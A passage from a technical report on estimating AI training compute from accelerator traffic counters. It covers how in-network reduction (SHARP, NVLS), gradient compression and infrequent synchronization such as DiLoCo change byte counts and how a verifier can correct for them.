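PCIe and chip-to-chip counters also include data unrelated to synchronizing copies of the model. Loading the training text adds only about 278 KB per step for a whole copy of the model in the Llama run. The accelerators receive this data, so a count of the bytes they send excludes it. Images and video are much larger, but they also count mainly as bytes received.

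Checkpoints do leave the accelerators. Suppose a checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model stores a four-byte copy of each parameter and two four-byte optimizer statistics per parameter, for a total of 96 GB. In a large group, an accelerator sends about 32 TB of gradients over 1,000 steps. If it also writes the whole checkpoint once in that time, its traffic increases by 0.3 percent. A verifier can ignore this unless checkpoints are very frequent or the group rarely synchronizes.

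Optimizer state in host memory can add far more. Developers keep it there when it does not fit in the accelerator's own memory, and the traffic depends on which chip updates the parameters:

| 8-billion-parameter model, full optimizer state for each accelerator | Sent to host per step | Received from host per step |
|---|---|---|
| Processor updates the parameters | 16 GB of gradients | 16 GB of new parameters |
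| Accelerator updates the parameters | 96 GB of parameters and optimizer state | 96 GB of parameters and optimizer state |

The all-reduce in a large group sends 32 GB per accelerator, so the total would be 1.5 times as large in the first case and four times as large in the second. These figures assume that the whole optimizer state moves back and forth at every step. If 1,024 accelerators divide the state among themselves, as in ZeRO stage 1, each sends at most about 94 MB of it per step, which hardly affects the total.

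The verifier can separate some of this traffic by comparing counters. If all of an accelerator's network traffic leaves through its PCIe connection, the verifier can subtract the network-port total from the PCIe total, both without headers, to find how much data went elsewhere. This is particularly useful where storage shares the connection. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ConnectX-8 Is A SuperNIC Designed For Blackwell Systems*, the network card in the GB300 NVL72 contains a PCIe switch that also connects the processor, the accelerator and a solid-state drive. The accelerator's PCIe counter could therefore include a checkpoint that was written to that drive and never reached the network port.

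The remainder may still contain synchronization traffic. If an accelerator sends 16 GB of gradients to host memory and receives 16 GB of parameters, the host processor could be updating only that accelerator's copy of the model, or it could first be combining the gradients with those of other accelerators in the server. The complete meter records the same totals in both cases, so the verifier needs information about the software to decide whether the bytes belong in the estimate of gradient traffic.

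## Correcting for gradients added inside switches

The ring formula assumes that the accelerators add up the gradients themselves. Some switches can add them instead, which is called in-network reduction, and each accelerator then usually sends fewer bytes for the same model.

Suppose four accelerators connect to one such switch, and each holds a gradient of S bytes. Each accelerator sends its whole gradient to the switch, which adds the four values for each parameter as the data arrives and sends a copy of the S-byte sum to every accelerator. Each accelerator therefore sends S bytes and receives S bytes. In a ring of four, it would have sent 1.5S bytes, and in a large ring almost 2S.

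For the 8-billion-parameter model in a large group, an accelerator would send about 16 GB per step instead of almost 32 GB. A verifier who assumed a ring would halve the 16 GB and estimate a model of 4 billion parameters. The estimate of training compute would also be half the true value. The correct relation for an all-reduce in the switch is therefore 6 × G × M × B / b instead of 3 × G × M × B / b.

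Accelerators send fewer bytes because the switch copies the finished sum to all of them, rather than because it adds the gradients. An accelerator has to send its whole gradient once with either a switch or a ring, but in a ring it must then also pass on finished parts of the sum. Adding the gradients in the switch reduces the bytes that accelerators receive, because one sum arrives instead of many partial ones.

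NVIDIA has two versions of this technology. SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol) works in InfiniBand switches, and NVLink SHARP, or NVLS, works in the NVSwitch chips of a server or rack.

### SHARP on InfiniBand

SHARP arranges the switches in a tree, with the servers at the bottom. Each switch adds up the data from below and forwards one result upward. The top switch completes the sum and sends it back down, and the switches on the way copy it for each branch. Graham, Levi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* that the data from each source enters the network only once. A network port that contributes S bytes to an all-reduce therefore sends S bytes plus headers.

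The original SHARP protocol limited messages to hundreds of bytes. Streaming aggregation, which Graham and colleagues describe, arrived with the Quantum generation of InfiniBand switches. It removed that limit and made SHARP practical for gradients. NVIDIA's *General Information* lists support in Quantum switches, Quantum-2 switches and some Quantum-3 models, together with ConnectX-6 or later adapters.

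A cluster can have this hardware without using it in a training run. NCCL uses SHARP through a method called CollNet, which is off by default according to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*. The operator has to install a plugin and switch CollNet on, and the servers need GPUDirect RDMA. Without evidence that the operator did this, a verifier should start from the ring formula for InfiniBand traffic.

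Even with SHARP on, some exchanges may still use rings or trees. NVIDIA supports streaming aggregation for only one communicator, which is NCCL's term for a group of accelerators that exchange data. A first-generation Quantum switch can also run only one streaming tree at a time. If an aggregation fails during a run, the software can return to an ordinary all-reduce, which would roughly double the bytes per step even though the model had not changed.

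### NVLink SHARP

NVLS needs slightly more than S bytes because the accelerators control the exchange. *MSCCL++* (2025) describes the two instructions they use. One collects the values stored at the same position on every accelerator, adds them in the switch and returns the sum to the accelerator that requested it. The other sends a value to the switch, which writes it to all the accelerators.

To perform an all-reduce among N accelerators, the software makes each one responsible for 1/N of the gradient:

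| Operation | Sent by each accelerator | Received by each accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Load and reduce: each accelerator requests the sum of its own part | S (its values for all N parts) | S/N (the sum of its own part) |
| Store and broadcast: each accelerator distributes its finished part | S/N | S (all N finished parts) |
| **Total** | **S × (1 + 1/N)** | **S × (1 + 1/N)** |

Jiang, Su and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same volume in *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network*. Like NCCL, they also express it as the ratio of all-reduce speed to link speed, which for NVLS is N/(N + 1), the inverse of 1 + 1/N. The extra S/N arises because the switch has to return each sum to the accelerator that requested it, which then sends it back to the switch for distribution.

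The difference from a ring depends on the size of the group. For the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Accelerators (N) | Sent by each in a ring | Sent by each with NVLS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| 3 | 21.3 GB | 21.3 GB |
| 4 | 24 GB | 20 GB |
| 8 | 28 GB | 18 GB |
| 72 | 31.6 GB | 16.2 GB |

With two accelerators, NVLS would increase the traffic. In a server with eight accelerators, a verifier who applied the ring formula to the NVLS reading would estimate 5.1 billion parameters instead of the actual 8 billion. The error approaches a factor of two only in a group as large as an NVL72 rack.

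NVLS requires third-generation NVSwitch chips and Hopper or later accelerators, so the H100 can use it and the A100 cannot. NCCL has supported NVLS since version 2.17 and enables it by default wherever the hardware allows. NCCL selects a method for each exchange, so it may not always use NVLS, but a verifier should treat its use as likely on an H100 server. The operator must choose to enable SHARP on InfiniBand.

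The correction also applies to the tensor-parallel traffic that a verifier can use to count tokens. If the Llama 3.1 405B run had used NVLS for these exchanges, each accelerator would have sent 145 GB per step instead of 226 GB. A verifier who expected a ring would estimate a batch of about 10 million tokens, not 16 million. With NVLS, the relation for a dense model becomes

training compute = 9 × h/(t + 1) × tensor-parallel bytes sent by all accelerators.

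For Llama's width and 8-way tensor parallelism, this is 16,384 operations per byte, compared with about 10,500 for a ring.

Future switches may need different correction factors. Jiang and colleagues propose a switch that starts the exchange itself and distributes each sum immediately, so every accelerator would send exactly S. They built a prototype from programmable chips and simulated a system of eight accelerators. Their switch could also add low-precision numbers that have separate scale factors, which they say NVLS cannot do even in NVIDIA's Rubin generation.

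### Other networks and accelerators

NVIDIA's *Spectrum-X NCCL Plugin* covers both InfiniBand and Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet platform, but it describes SHARP as a technology of InfiniBand switches. Switches from other manufacturers may have their own functions for adding gradients, so a verifier should check the switch model and its settings before applying the ring formula to Ethernet traffic.

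AMD accelerators usually communicate through RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL. RCCL accepts the setting that turns on NVLS in NCCL, but AMD's *RCCL environment variables* explains that the setting has no effect because RCCL doesn't implement NVLS. A verifier who finds the setting in a configuration file for RCCL should not correct the byte count for it.

### Sharded training needs both directions

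The factor of two applies to an all-reduce. Hu and colleagues found that NCCL can also use NVLS for the separate reduce-scatters and all-gathers of sharded data parallelism. Each accelerator still sends S in a reduce-scatter, but only S/N in an all-gather.

Stage 3 performs two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter, so the bytes sent can fall by much more than half. The table compares the two methods for the 8-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators in one server:

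| Traffic per accelerator per step | Sent | Received | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, ring | 28 GB | 28 GB | 56 GB |
| Ordinary data parallelism, NVLS | 18 GB | 18 GB | 36 GB |
| Stage 3, ring | 42 GB | 42 GB | 84 GB |
| Stage 3, NVLS | 20 GB | 34 GB | 54 GB |

A verifier who knew that the run used stage 3 but assumed a ring would estimate 3.8 billion parameters from the 20 GB sent. With 72 accelerators, the estimate would be off by a factor of almost three.

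Adding the traffic in both directions gives the same correction for both kinds of training. Each reduce-scatter or all-gather moves a combined S × (1 + 1/N) with NVLS and 2S × (N − 1)/N with a ring. NVLS therefore reduces the combined traffic to 64 percent of the ring's on eight accelerators, and to about half in a large group.

### Different methods inside and between servers

A large run can use one method inside its servers and another between them. Suppose that the 8-billion-parameter model trains by ordinary data parallelism on 1,024 accelerators in 128 servers of eight, with NVLS inside each server and rings between servers. One step then has three stages:

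1. The accelerators in each server perform a reduce-scatter through the NVLink switch. Each sends 16 GB and receives 2 GB, which is one-eighth of the server's summed gradient.
2. Each accelerator exchanges its 2 GB with the accelerators that hold the same part in the other 127 servers. It sends 3.97 GB over the network, as in a two-level exchange without NVLS.
3. Each accelerator sends its finished 2 GB to the NVLink switch, which copies it to all eight accelerators in the server.

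Each accelerator sends 18 GB over NVLink and 3.97 GB over the network, or 21.97 GB in total. NCCL's built-in NVLS Tree combination uses a tree between servers instead of a ring, but the average network traffic is the same.

If SHARP replaced the rings, each accelerator would send its 2 GB into the network only once. The table shows all four combinations and the model size a verifier would estimate for each by assuming rings everywhere. The last column uses only the traffic leaving a server.

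| Inside servers | Between servers | NVLink | Network | Estimate from both | Estimate from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Ring | 28 GB | 3.97 GB | 8.0 billion | 7.9 billion |
| NVLS | Ring | 18 GB | 3.97 GB | 5.5 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Ring | SHARP | 28 GB | 2 GB | 7.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| NVLS | SHARP | 18 GB | 2 GB | 5.0 billion | 4.0 billion |

The network reading is the better starting point for a run of this kind because it doesn't depend on whether the software used NVLS. The verifier only has to find out whether the InfiniBand switches used SHARP.

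### Faster exchanges and fewer bytes

Published tests of in-network reduction mostly report speed, which is a poor guide to how many bytes it saves. Graham and colleagues compared SHARP with an all-reduce run on the servers' own processors, using 64 servers. SHARP was about twice as fast for 4 KB messages and 4.8 times as fast for 256 MB messages. The processor-based all-reduce sends almost 2S per server, so SHARP could have cut the bytes sent by only about half at either size.

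The effect on whole training runs was smaller. In the same work, SHARP improved performance by 18 percent on each of two training benchmarks, which ran on 24 and 32 servers. The gradient exchange takes up only part of each step, so even a much faster exchange shortens the run only moderately.

*Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) measured NCCL at 398 GB/s with a ring and 479 GB/s with NVLS inside a server. Between servers, the speed rose from 191 GB/s with a ring to 364 GB/s with NVLS Tree, which NCCL used for messages of at least 4 MiB. A similar gain in speed could accompany very different changes in network traffic, depending on the number of servers. For gradients of size S on two servers of eight accelerators each, a tree between the servers sends S per server and a single ring sends 1.875S, but with 128 servers both send almost 2S.

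NVIDIA's benchmark can also mislead a verifier who converts its reported speed into bytes. In an NVIDIA example with SHARP enabled, 1,024 processes, eight per server, all-reduced 2.15 GB in 22.6 milliseconds. The benchmark reported a "bus bandwidth" of 189.7 GB/s. Multiplying that by the time gives 4.3 GB, but each server would have sent only about 2.15 GB into the network, because the benchmark includes the ring factor in its bus bandwidth even when SHARP is on.

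### Finding out which method the software used

Software logs are the most direct evidence. NCCL can log which algorithm it chooses, and its profiler plugins can record individual exchanges. NVIDIA's NetInspector, for example, stores the message size and duration of each exchange. An operator can also turn NVLS off with a single setting, so a verifier could require this for declared runs, though it would slow them somewhat.

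These records can be incomplete even if the prover doesn't falsify them. *TokenWeave* (2025) explains that PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has let developers use NVLS without NCCL since version 2.6. Developers can also call the switch instructions from their own code, as *ParallelKittens* (2025) describes. An NCCL log that lists only rings therefore doesn't rule out addition in the switch.

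An accelerator's byte counter should agree with the counter on the switch port at the other end of the link whether the switch sums data or only forwards it, so comparing them doesn't settle the matter either. In sharded training, it is more useful to compare the totals for the two directions. In the stage 3 example, the switch receives 160 GB from the eight accelerators and sends them 272 GB, which would be impossible if it only forwarded data. In an ordinary all-reduce, the two totals match, so this test cannot detect NVLS.

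InfiniBand switches offer better evidence because they have separate counters for SHARP. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool `ibdiagnet` can read the number of packets that each switch's aggregation unit has sent, along with acknowledgements and retries. If the count stays at zero during a training run, the unit sent no sums. If it rises, the verifier can compare it with the traffic on the accelerators' ports. A 16 GB gradient takes 3.9 million packets of 4,096 bytes, so a few thousand packets could not carry even one copy of the sum.

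The Aggregation Manager, the network management program that sets up the SHARP trees, is another source of evidence. According to NVIDIA's *sharp_am Telemetry*, it can report how many SHARP jobs are running, grouped by number of network adapters, with a top category of 1,025 or more. This would give the verifier a rough indication of the cluster's size, which the byte counters can hardly provide. However, the telemetry is off by default, and the verifier would have to control the management software to rely on it.

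If the method remains unknown, the verifier can report a range. Suppose each accelerator in a large group sends 32 GB of two-byte gradient values per step in ordinary data parallelism. The model has 8 billion parameters if the accelerators used a ring and 16 billion if a switch added the gradients. The same reading therefore gives a compute estimate between 3 × G × M × B / b and 6 × G × M × B / b. If the higher figure is below a legal threshold, the verifier doesn't need to know which method the run used.

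## Correcting for compressed and low-precision gradients

Software can also shrink the gradient before it leaves the accelerator. Suppose the accelerators training the 8-billion-parameter model still synchronize at every step, but use 4 bits per gradient value instead of 16. In a large group, each accelerator then sends 8 GB per step instead of 32 GB. A verifier who assumes two bytes per value would infer a model of 2 billion parameters, underestimating both model size and training compute by a factor of four.

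### Three ways to shrink a gradient

Quantization uses fewer bits for each value. For example, a gradient of four values, 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04, fills 8 bytes at two bytes each. A 4-bit code can represent the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The software divides every value by a scale factor of 0.1, so that the largest becomes 7, and rounds the results to 7, −3, 1 and 0. The receiver multiplies these by 0.1 and gets 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The codes take 2 bytes and the scale factor another 2.

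Rounding to the nearest code would turn a value like −0.04 into 0 at every step. Stochastic rounding instead gives it the code −1, which stands for −0.1, with a probability of 40 percent and the code 0 otherwise, so the result is correct on average.

Sparsification sends only the largest values. From the same four, the software might send only 0.70, but the message must also include that value's position. With two bytes for the value and four for the position, the message takes 6 bytes, which is three-quarters of the original size for a quarter of the values.

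Low-rank approximation compresses the gradient of a whole matrix of parameters. Suppose this gradient has the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9). Each row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the software can send that row and the multipliers (2, 1, 3), six numbers instead of nine. Real gradients don't fit this pattern exactly, so the software approximates them by adding up several products, each of one row and its multipliers. The number of products is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, an approximation of rank 32 takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 64-fold reduction.

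All three methods can use error feedback, in which each accelerator keeps whatever the compressed message left out and adds it to the next gradient. Suppose one value in the gradient is 0.4 at every step, and the software can send only whole numbers:

| Step | New gradient | With the remainder added | Sent | Remainder kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
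| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

After five steps, the accelerator has sent a total of 2, which is the correct sum. Without error feedback, it would have sent 0 every time. The remainders take up memory but add no traffic, because they never leave the accelerator.

### From 1-bit SGD to PowerSGD

Gradient compression predates large language models. 1-bit SGD, from 2014, sent little more than the sign of each gradient value and relied on error feedback. The survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020) calls it the pioneer of the field and reports a tenfold speedup on a speech network with little loss of accuracy. In *QSGD* (2016), Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues developed quantization methods with a mathematical guarantee that training converges.

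Deep Gradient Compression (2017) used sparsification. Methods that combine sparsification with error feedback have reached compression ratios above 500, according to *Trends and Advancements in Deep Neural Network Communication* (2020).

*PowerSGD* (2019) introduced a practical low-rank method and tested it on a small language model. Rank 4 compressed the gradient by a factor of 105 and gave a validation loss of 5.58. Rank 32 compressed it by a factor of only 14 but gave a loss of 4.97, similar to the loss without compression. OpenAI later used PowerSGD to train its image generator DALL-E. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) reports that the gradients for some parameters, including the embeddings, were left uncompressed, so the ratio for the compressed matrices did not apply to the whole gradient.

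Sending fewer bytes did not always save time. *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (2021) timed one training step of an image network on 96 accelerators. The step took 262 milliseconds without compression, 470 with PowerSGD and 1,042 with signSGD, which sends only the sign of each gradient value. An operator with a fast network therefore had little reason to compress, though a prover trying to hide a run might accept the delay.

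### What large runs send today

Many large runs add up gradients in four-byte numbers, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. *ZipCCL* (2026) explains that adding a small number to a large one in a less precise format can lose the small one. Some developers now send gradients as two-byte numbers, and each receiver adds them locally in four-byte precision.

*MegaScale-MoE* (2025), which describes ByteDance's training system, reports that this halved the gradient traffic. A 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model had nearly identical loss curves when trained with each format. ByteDance also used the system to train a model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active per token, on more than 10,000 accelerators. Its loss kept falling for months, but without a second run for comparison, we can't tell whether compression made the result slightly worse.

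DeepSeek does something similar for its V4 models. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes stochastically rounding the experts' gradients to two bytes, which halves their traffic. A verifier who assumed that all gradients used this format could therefore be wrong about the rest of the model.

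Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled comparison in *SS-HSDP*. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8.1 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, on 100 billion tokens using 128 accelerators. One run used four-byte gradients throughout, another used two bytes inside servers and four between them, and a third used two bytes everywhere. The third run's final loss was 0.0011 lower than the first's, a difference of less than 0.05 percent. With one run per format, this difference is too small to show a benefit, but it is good evidence that two-byte gradients do very little harm at this size.

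Parameter gathers can use a different format from gradient sums. MegaScale-MoE halves this traffic by storing and sending parameters in one byte each. NVIDIA's Megatron Core software does the same with some 8-bit formats, but *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists two exceptions:

- MXFP8, the default 8-bit format on Blackwell accelerators, needs one version of the parameters for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. Sending both would take two bytes per parameter, so the software sends ordinary two-byte numbers instead.
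- With NVFP4, a 4-bit format, the software does send both versions. The traffic is therefore about one byte per parameter, not half a byte.

Even the name of the format does not determine how many bytes are sent per parameter. Xiang and colleagues' software also trains with MXFP8, but it quantizes parameters in square blocks and sends each parameter in one byte plus scale factors.

The precision of a run's arithmetic is an even poorer guide to the precision of its gradients. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens with 4-bit arithmetic, whose loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit run. But Megatron Core's guidance for 8-bit and 4-bit training is to keep the main gradients in their original precision. A verifier who assumed 4-bit gradients because a run used "4-bit training" could overestimate the model's size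 by a factor of four or more.

### Eight bits and four bits

Developers can compress gradients further, but the evidence on quality comes from smaller models. In *GeoFP8*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 300 and 600 million parameters with 8-bit gradients, which cut the gradient data by 75 percent compared with 32-bit gradients. On 64 accelerators, simple rounding shortened the larger model's training by 10.8 percent. Their own method, which transforms the most sensitive gradients before rounding them, shortened it by 7.6 percent and did less harm to the model's performance on test tasks.

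In stage 3 training, *ZeRO++* gathers parameters in 8 bits for the forward pass, gathers them only inside each server for the backward pass, and sends gradients in 4 bits. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* calculates that this reduces the traffic between servers from 3S to 0.75S, where S is the size of the gradients at two bytes each. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is 12 GB per step instead of 48 GB. A verifier who knew that the run used stage 3 but not that it used ZeRO++ would again infer 2 billion parameters.

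ZeRO++ rounds gradients to 4 bits twice, once within each server and once between servers, and *SDP4Bit* (2024) warns that the errors can accumulate. SDP4Bit instead uses 8 bits within each server and 4 bits between servers. For parameters, it sends the quantized change since the previous step, which introduces less error than quantizing the parameters themselves.

*Echo* (2026) reports the loss measured with 4-bit communication, although for tensor-parallel activations instead of gradients. A model with 600 million parameters, split over four accelerators and trained on 10 billion tokens, reached a loss of 3.225, compared with 3.197 for 16-bit communication. The gap is less than 0.9 percent, but the 4-bit run used a higher learning rate, which helped it. A verifier who estimates token counts from tensor-parallel traffic also has to allow for low-precision communication. If the Llama 3.1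 405B run had used 4-bit exchanges, a verifier who assumed 16-bit ones would have estimated a batch of about 4 million tokens instead of 16 million.

### Nominal ratios and bytes on the wire

A change from 16 bits to 4 has a nominal compression ratio of 4, but the ratio at the byte counter is usually different.

Scale factors account for a small part of the gap. If every block of 32 four-bit values has a one-byte scale factor, the block takes 17 bytes instead of 16, and two-byte gradients are 3.76 times as large instead of 4 times. *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026) reports that 8-bit gradients on eight accelerators needed 0.508 times the traffic of two-byte gradients, not 0.5. A four-byte scale factor for every 256 values would explain the difference.

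Compressed gradients still need packet headers. Compression makes messages smaller, so NCCL may more often use a protocol that adds flags to the data. Padding can add bytes as well. DeepSeek pads some of its gradient buffers so that every accelerator handles an equal amount, which typically increases memory use by less than 10 percent and presumably the traffic for those gradients by a similar share.

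Much larger errors arise because accelerators often cannot add up compressed data along a ring. Two sparse gradients, for example, generally contain values for different positions, as *Evaluation and Optimization of Gradient Compression for Distributed Deep Learning* (2023) points out. The accelerators can instead gather all the sparse messages and add them locally, but the traffic then grows with the size of the group.

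Suppose each accelerator keeps only the largest 0.1 percent of the gradient of the 8-billion-parameter model. That leaves 8 million values, and with two bytes per value and four per position, the message is 48 MB. The nominal compression ratio is 1,000, but the position data reduces the ratio for a single message to 333. In a group of eight, each accelerator sends 336 MB per step, compared with 28 GB without compression. But in a ring of 1,024, each accelerator sends its own message and forwards nearly all the others, for a total of 49 GB, compared with 32 GB without compression. A verifier who assumed an ordinary all-reduce would infer from the 49 GB that the model had 12 billion parameters.

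PowerSGD avoids this problem because the accelerators can add up its two factors in two small all-reduces.

Quantized gradients are also difficult to add, because the codes may have different scale factors and their sum may exceed the range of the format. NCCL has supported 8-bit numbers since version 2.24, but *AGoQ* (2026) notes that adding gradients in that format can easily overflow. Decompressing and recompressing the sum at every accelerator in the ring takes time and adds errors. *DynamiQ* (Han and Vargaftik, 2026) presents a format and a fast routine for doing this, and reports about 99.9 percent of the accuracy obtained with two-byte gradients.

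A more common solution replaces the reduce-scatter with an all-to-all. Each accelerator compresses the pieces of its gradient and sends each piece to the accelerator responsible for it, which decompresses the pieces it receives and adds them. *LoCo* (2024), another 4-bit method, does this to avoid repeated compression. Each accelerator sends the same total as in a ring with the same format, but much more of it can leave the server. The table covers only the reduce-scatter of the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 accelerators in servers of eight, and excludes scale factors. The last column gives the model size that a verifier would infer from the network traffic by assuming a ring that sends two-byte values.

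| Method | Sent by each accelerator | Leaving each server | Inferred model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-byte ring | 16 GB | 16 GB | 8 billion |
| 4-bit all-to-all among all accelerators | 4 GB | 32 GB | 16 billion |
| 4-bit all-to-all inside servers, then between them (ZeRO++) | 4 GB | 4 GB | 2 billion |
| 8-bit inside servers, 4-bit between them (SDP4Bit) | 7.5 GB | 4 GB | 2 billion |

In the second row, compression cuts the accelerators' total to a quarter but doubles the network traffic, because the all-to-all sends the separate gradients of all eight accelerators, whereas the ring sends only one partial sum from each server to the next.

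Lossless compression also complicates the correction, because the compression ratio depends on the data. *CIERA* (2026) describes a parameter gather that resends a block's exponents, the parts that give each number's rough size, only if any of them have changed since the previous step. It always sends each number's sign and remaining digits, which take up one of the two bytes in the usual format. The traffic is therefore at least one byte per parameter, but a verifier cannot predict the exact amount even with full knowledge of the software.

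### Effect on the estimate

In sharded training, the verifier needs two formats, one for the gradients and one for the updated parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model in stage 1, in a large group and without scale factors:

| Gradients | Parameters | Sent per step | Model size inferred by assuming two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | 2 bytes | 48 GB | 12 billion |
| 2 bytes | 2 bytes | 32 GB | 8 billion |
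| 2 bytes | 1 byte | 24 GB | 6 billion |
| 4 bits | 2 bytes | 20 GB | 5 billion |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 8 GB | 2 billion |

The compute estimate is off by the full factor of four only if gradients and parameters both use 4 bits. To correct it, the verifier replaces 2b in the relation between bytes and compute with the size of a gradient value plus the size of a parameter. For 4-bit gradients and two-byte parameters, that sum is 2.5 bytes instead of 4.

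### Establishing the format

The verifier can start with the training configuration. PyTorch's FSDP, for example, has separate precision settings for gradient sums and parameters. If the run uses separate compression code, the verifier also needs that code, a list of the parameters it skips, and the sizes of its blocks and scale factors.

Communication logs can confirm part of this. If a log gives the number of values and their data type for each exchange, the number of values times the size of each should match the byte counters. But compression software may pack two 4-bit values into each byte, and the log would then list ordinary bytes instead of 4-bit values.

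The ratio of NVLink bytes to network bytes gives some evidence of which gradient formats a run uses. In a two-level reduce-scatter on 1,024 accelerators in servers of eight, each accelerator sends about seven times as many bytes over NVLink as over the network if both use the same format. With SDP4Bit's formats, the ratio is about 14. That ratio would show that values sent inside a server take twice as many bits as those sent between servers, but not whether the formats are 16 and 8 bits or 8 and 4. This test works only if no tensor-parallel traffic uses NVLink.

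An all-to-all in place of a ring is weaker evidence of 4-bit compression, because DeepSeek uses one for two-byte gradients and expert parallelism also produces all-to-all traffic. Addition inside the network switches would be evidence against 4-bit compression, since a switch that simply added packed codes with separate scale factors would get the wrong sum.

If the verifier knows the number of steps and can examine a checkpoint, it can infer the gradient format by dividing the bytes sent per step by the number of values sent. An ordinary all-reduce sends about two values per parameter. If the checkpoint has 8 billion parameters and 8 GB is sent per step, each value therefore takes about half a byte. The verifier could also have the prover rerun a few steps with the declared software and compare the bytes per step with those of the original run. This would account for scale factors, padding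 and headers without separate calculations, although a prover might supply different software for the test.

Without such evidence, the range of possible model sizes is wide. A reading of 8 GB per step in a large group could come from a 1-billion-parameter model with four-byte gradients, a 2-billion-parameter model with two-byte gradients, or an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit gradients. With PowerSGD at a compression ratio of 14, the model could have 28 billion parameters. It is reasonable to assume two to four bytes per gradient value for a run that follows current practice. A verifier who suspects concealment would have to plan for 4 bits or less per value, because the prover may accept a slightly worse model.

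## Training methods that synchronize rarely

All the estimates so far assume that the copies of a model combine their gradients at every step. In low-communication training, each copy trains separately for many steps between exchanges. The number of these steps is the synchronization interval, H. With H = 100, the copies send about a hundredth of the bytes of an ordinary run with the same model, batch and number of steps. A verifier who doesn't know H and assumes an exchange at every step would underestimate the training compute by a factor of about 100.

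### How DiLoCo works

Most current methods are variants of DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trace the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model. DiLoCo repeats four operations:

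1. All copies start from the same parameters.
2. Each copy takes H ordinary training steps on its own part of the data.
3. Each copy subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The result is a pseudo-gradient, which has one value per parameter, like a real gradient. The copies average their pseudo-gradients, usually by an all-reduce.
4. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the old parameters, which gives every copy the same new starting point.

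Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and H local steps take it to 0.90 in one copy and 0.80 in another. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The simplest outer update subtracts 0.15 and gives 0.85, the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which adds a fraction of the changes from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves further. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging. Momentum adds no traffic, because each copy can compute it from averages it already has.

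### How far the volume falls

A pseudo-gradient is the same size as a gradient, so the ring formula still gives the bytes for each exchange. With n copies, each copy sends 2 × (n − 1)/n × S bytes every H steps. Compression reduces S as it would for an ordinary gradient.

The table applies this to the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion tokens with a global batch of 4 million tokens, which takes 250,000 steps. The run uses eight copies of the model.

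| H | Exchanges | Sent by each copy, 2 bytes per value | Sent by each copy, 1 byte per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 7 PB | 3.5 PB |
| 100 | 2,500 | 70 TB | 35 TB |
| 500 | 500 | 14 TB | 7 TB |

The arithmetic in all six cases is the same 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If X is the number of bytes one copy sends to the others over the whole run, the relation between bytes and compute becomes

training compute = 3 × H × G × X / b × n/(n − 1).

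The last factor matters more here than in ordinary training because the number of copies is often small. With eight copies, omitting it makes the estimate 12.5 percent too low. An error in H is far more serious. A verifier who measured 14 TB and assumed that the copies synchronized at every step would infer a run of only 500 steps and about 10²⁰ FLOP.

Published reductions in communication also depend on the baseline. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 400-fold reduction, which comes from exchanging once every 100 steps and using one byte per value instead of four. Compared with an ordinary run that sends two-byte gradients, the reduction is 200-fold.

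### Synchronizing in parts and without waiting

DiLoCo lowers the total but not the peak, since all the parameters still cross the link at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them in turn. In the example with H = 100, ordinary DiLoCo sends 28 GB in one burst every 100 steps. With 20 fragments, Streaming DiLoCo would send 1.4 GB every 5 steps, so a link with a twentieth of the capacity could finish each transfer in the same time. The copies can also keep training during a transfer and apply the result a few steps later. A cumulative counter would show the same total for both methods, but an alarm triggered by bursts would be less likely to detect Streaming DiLoCo.

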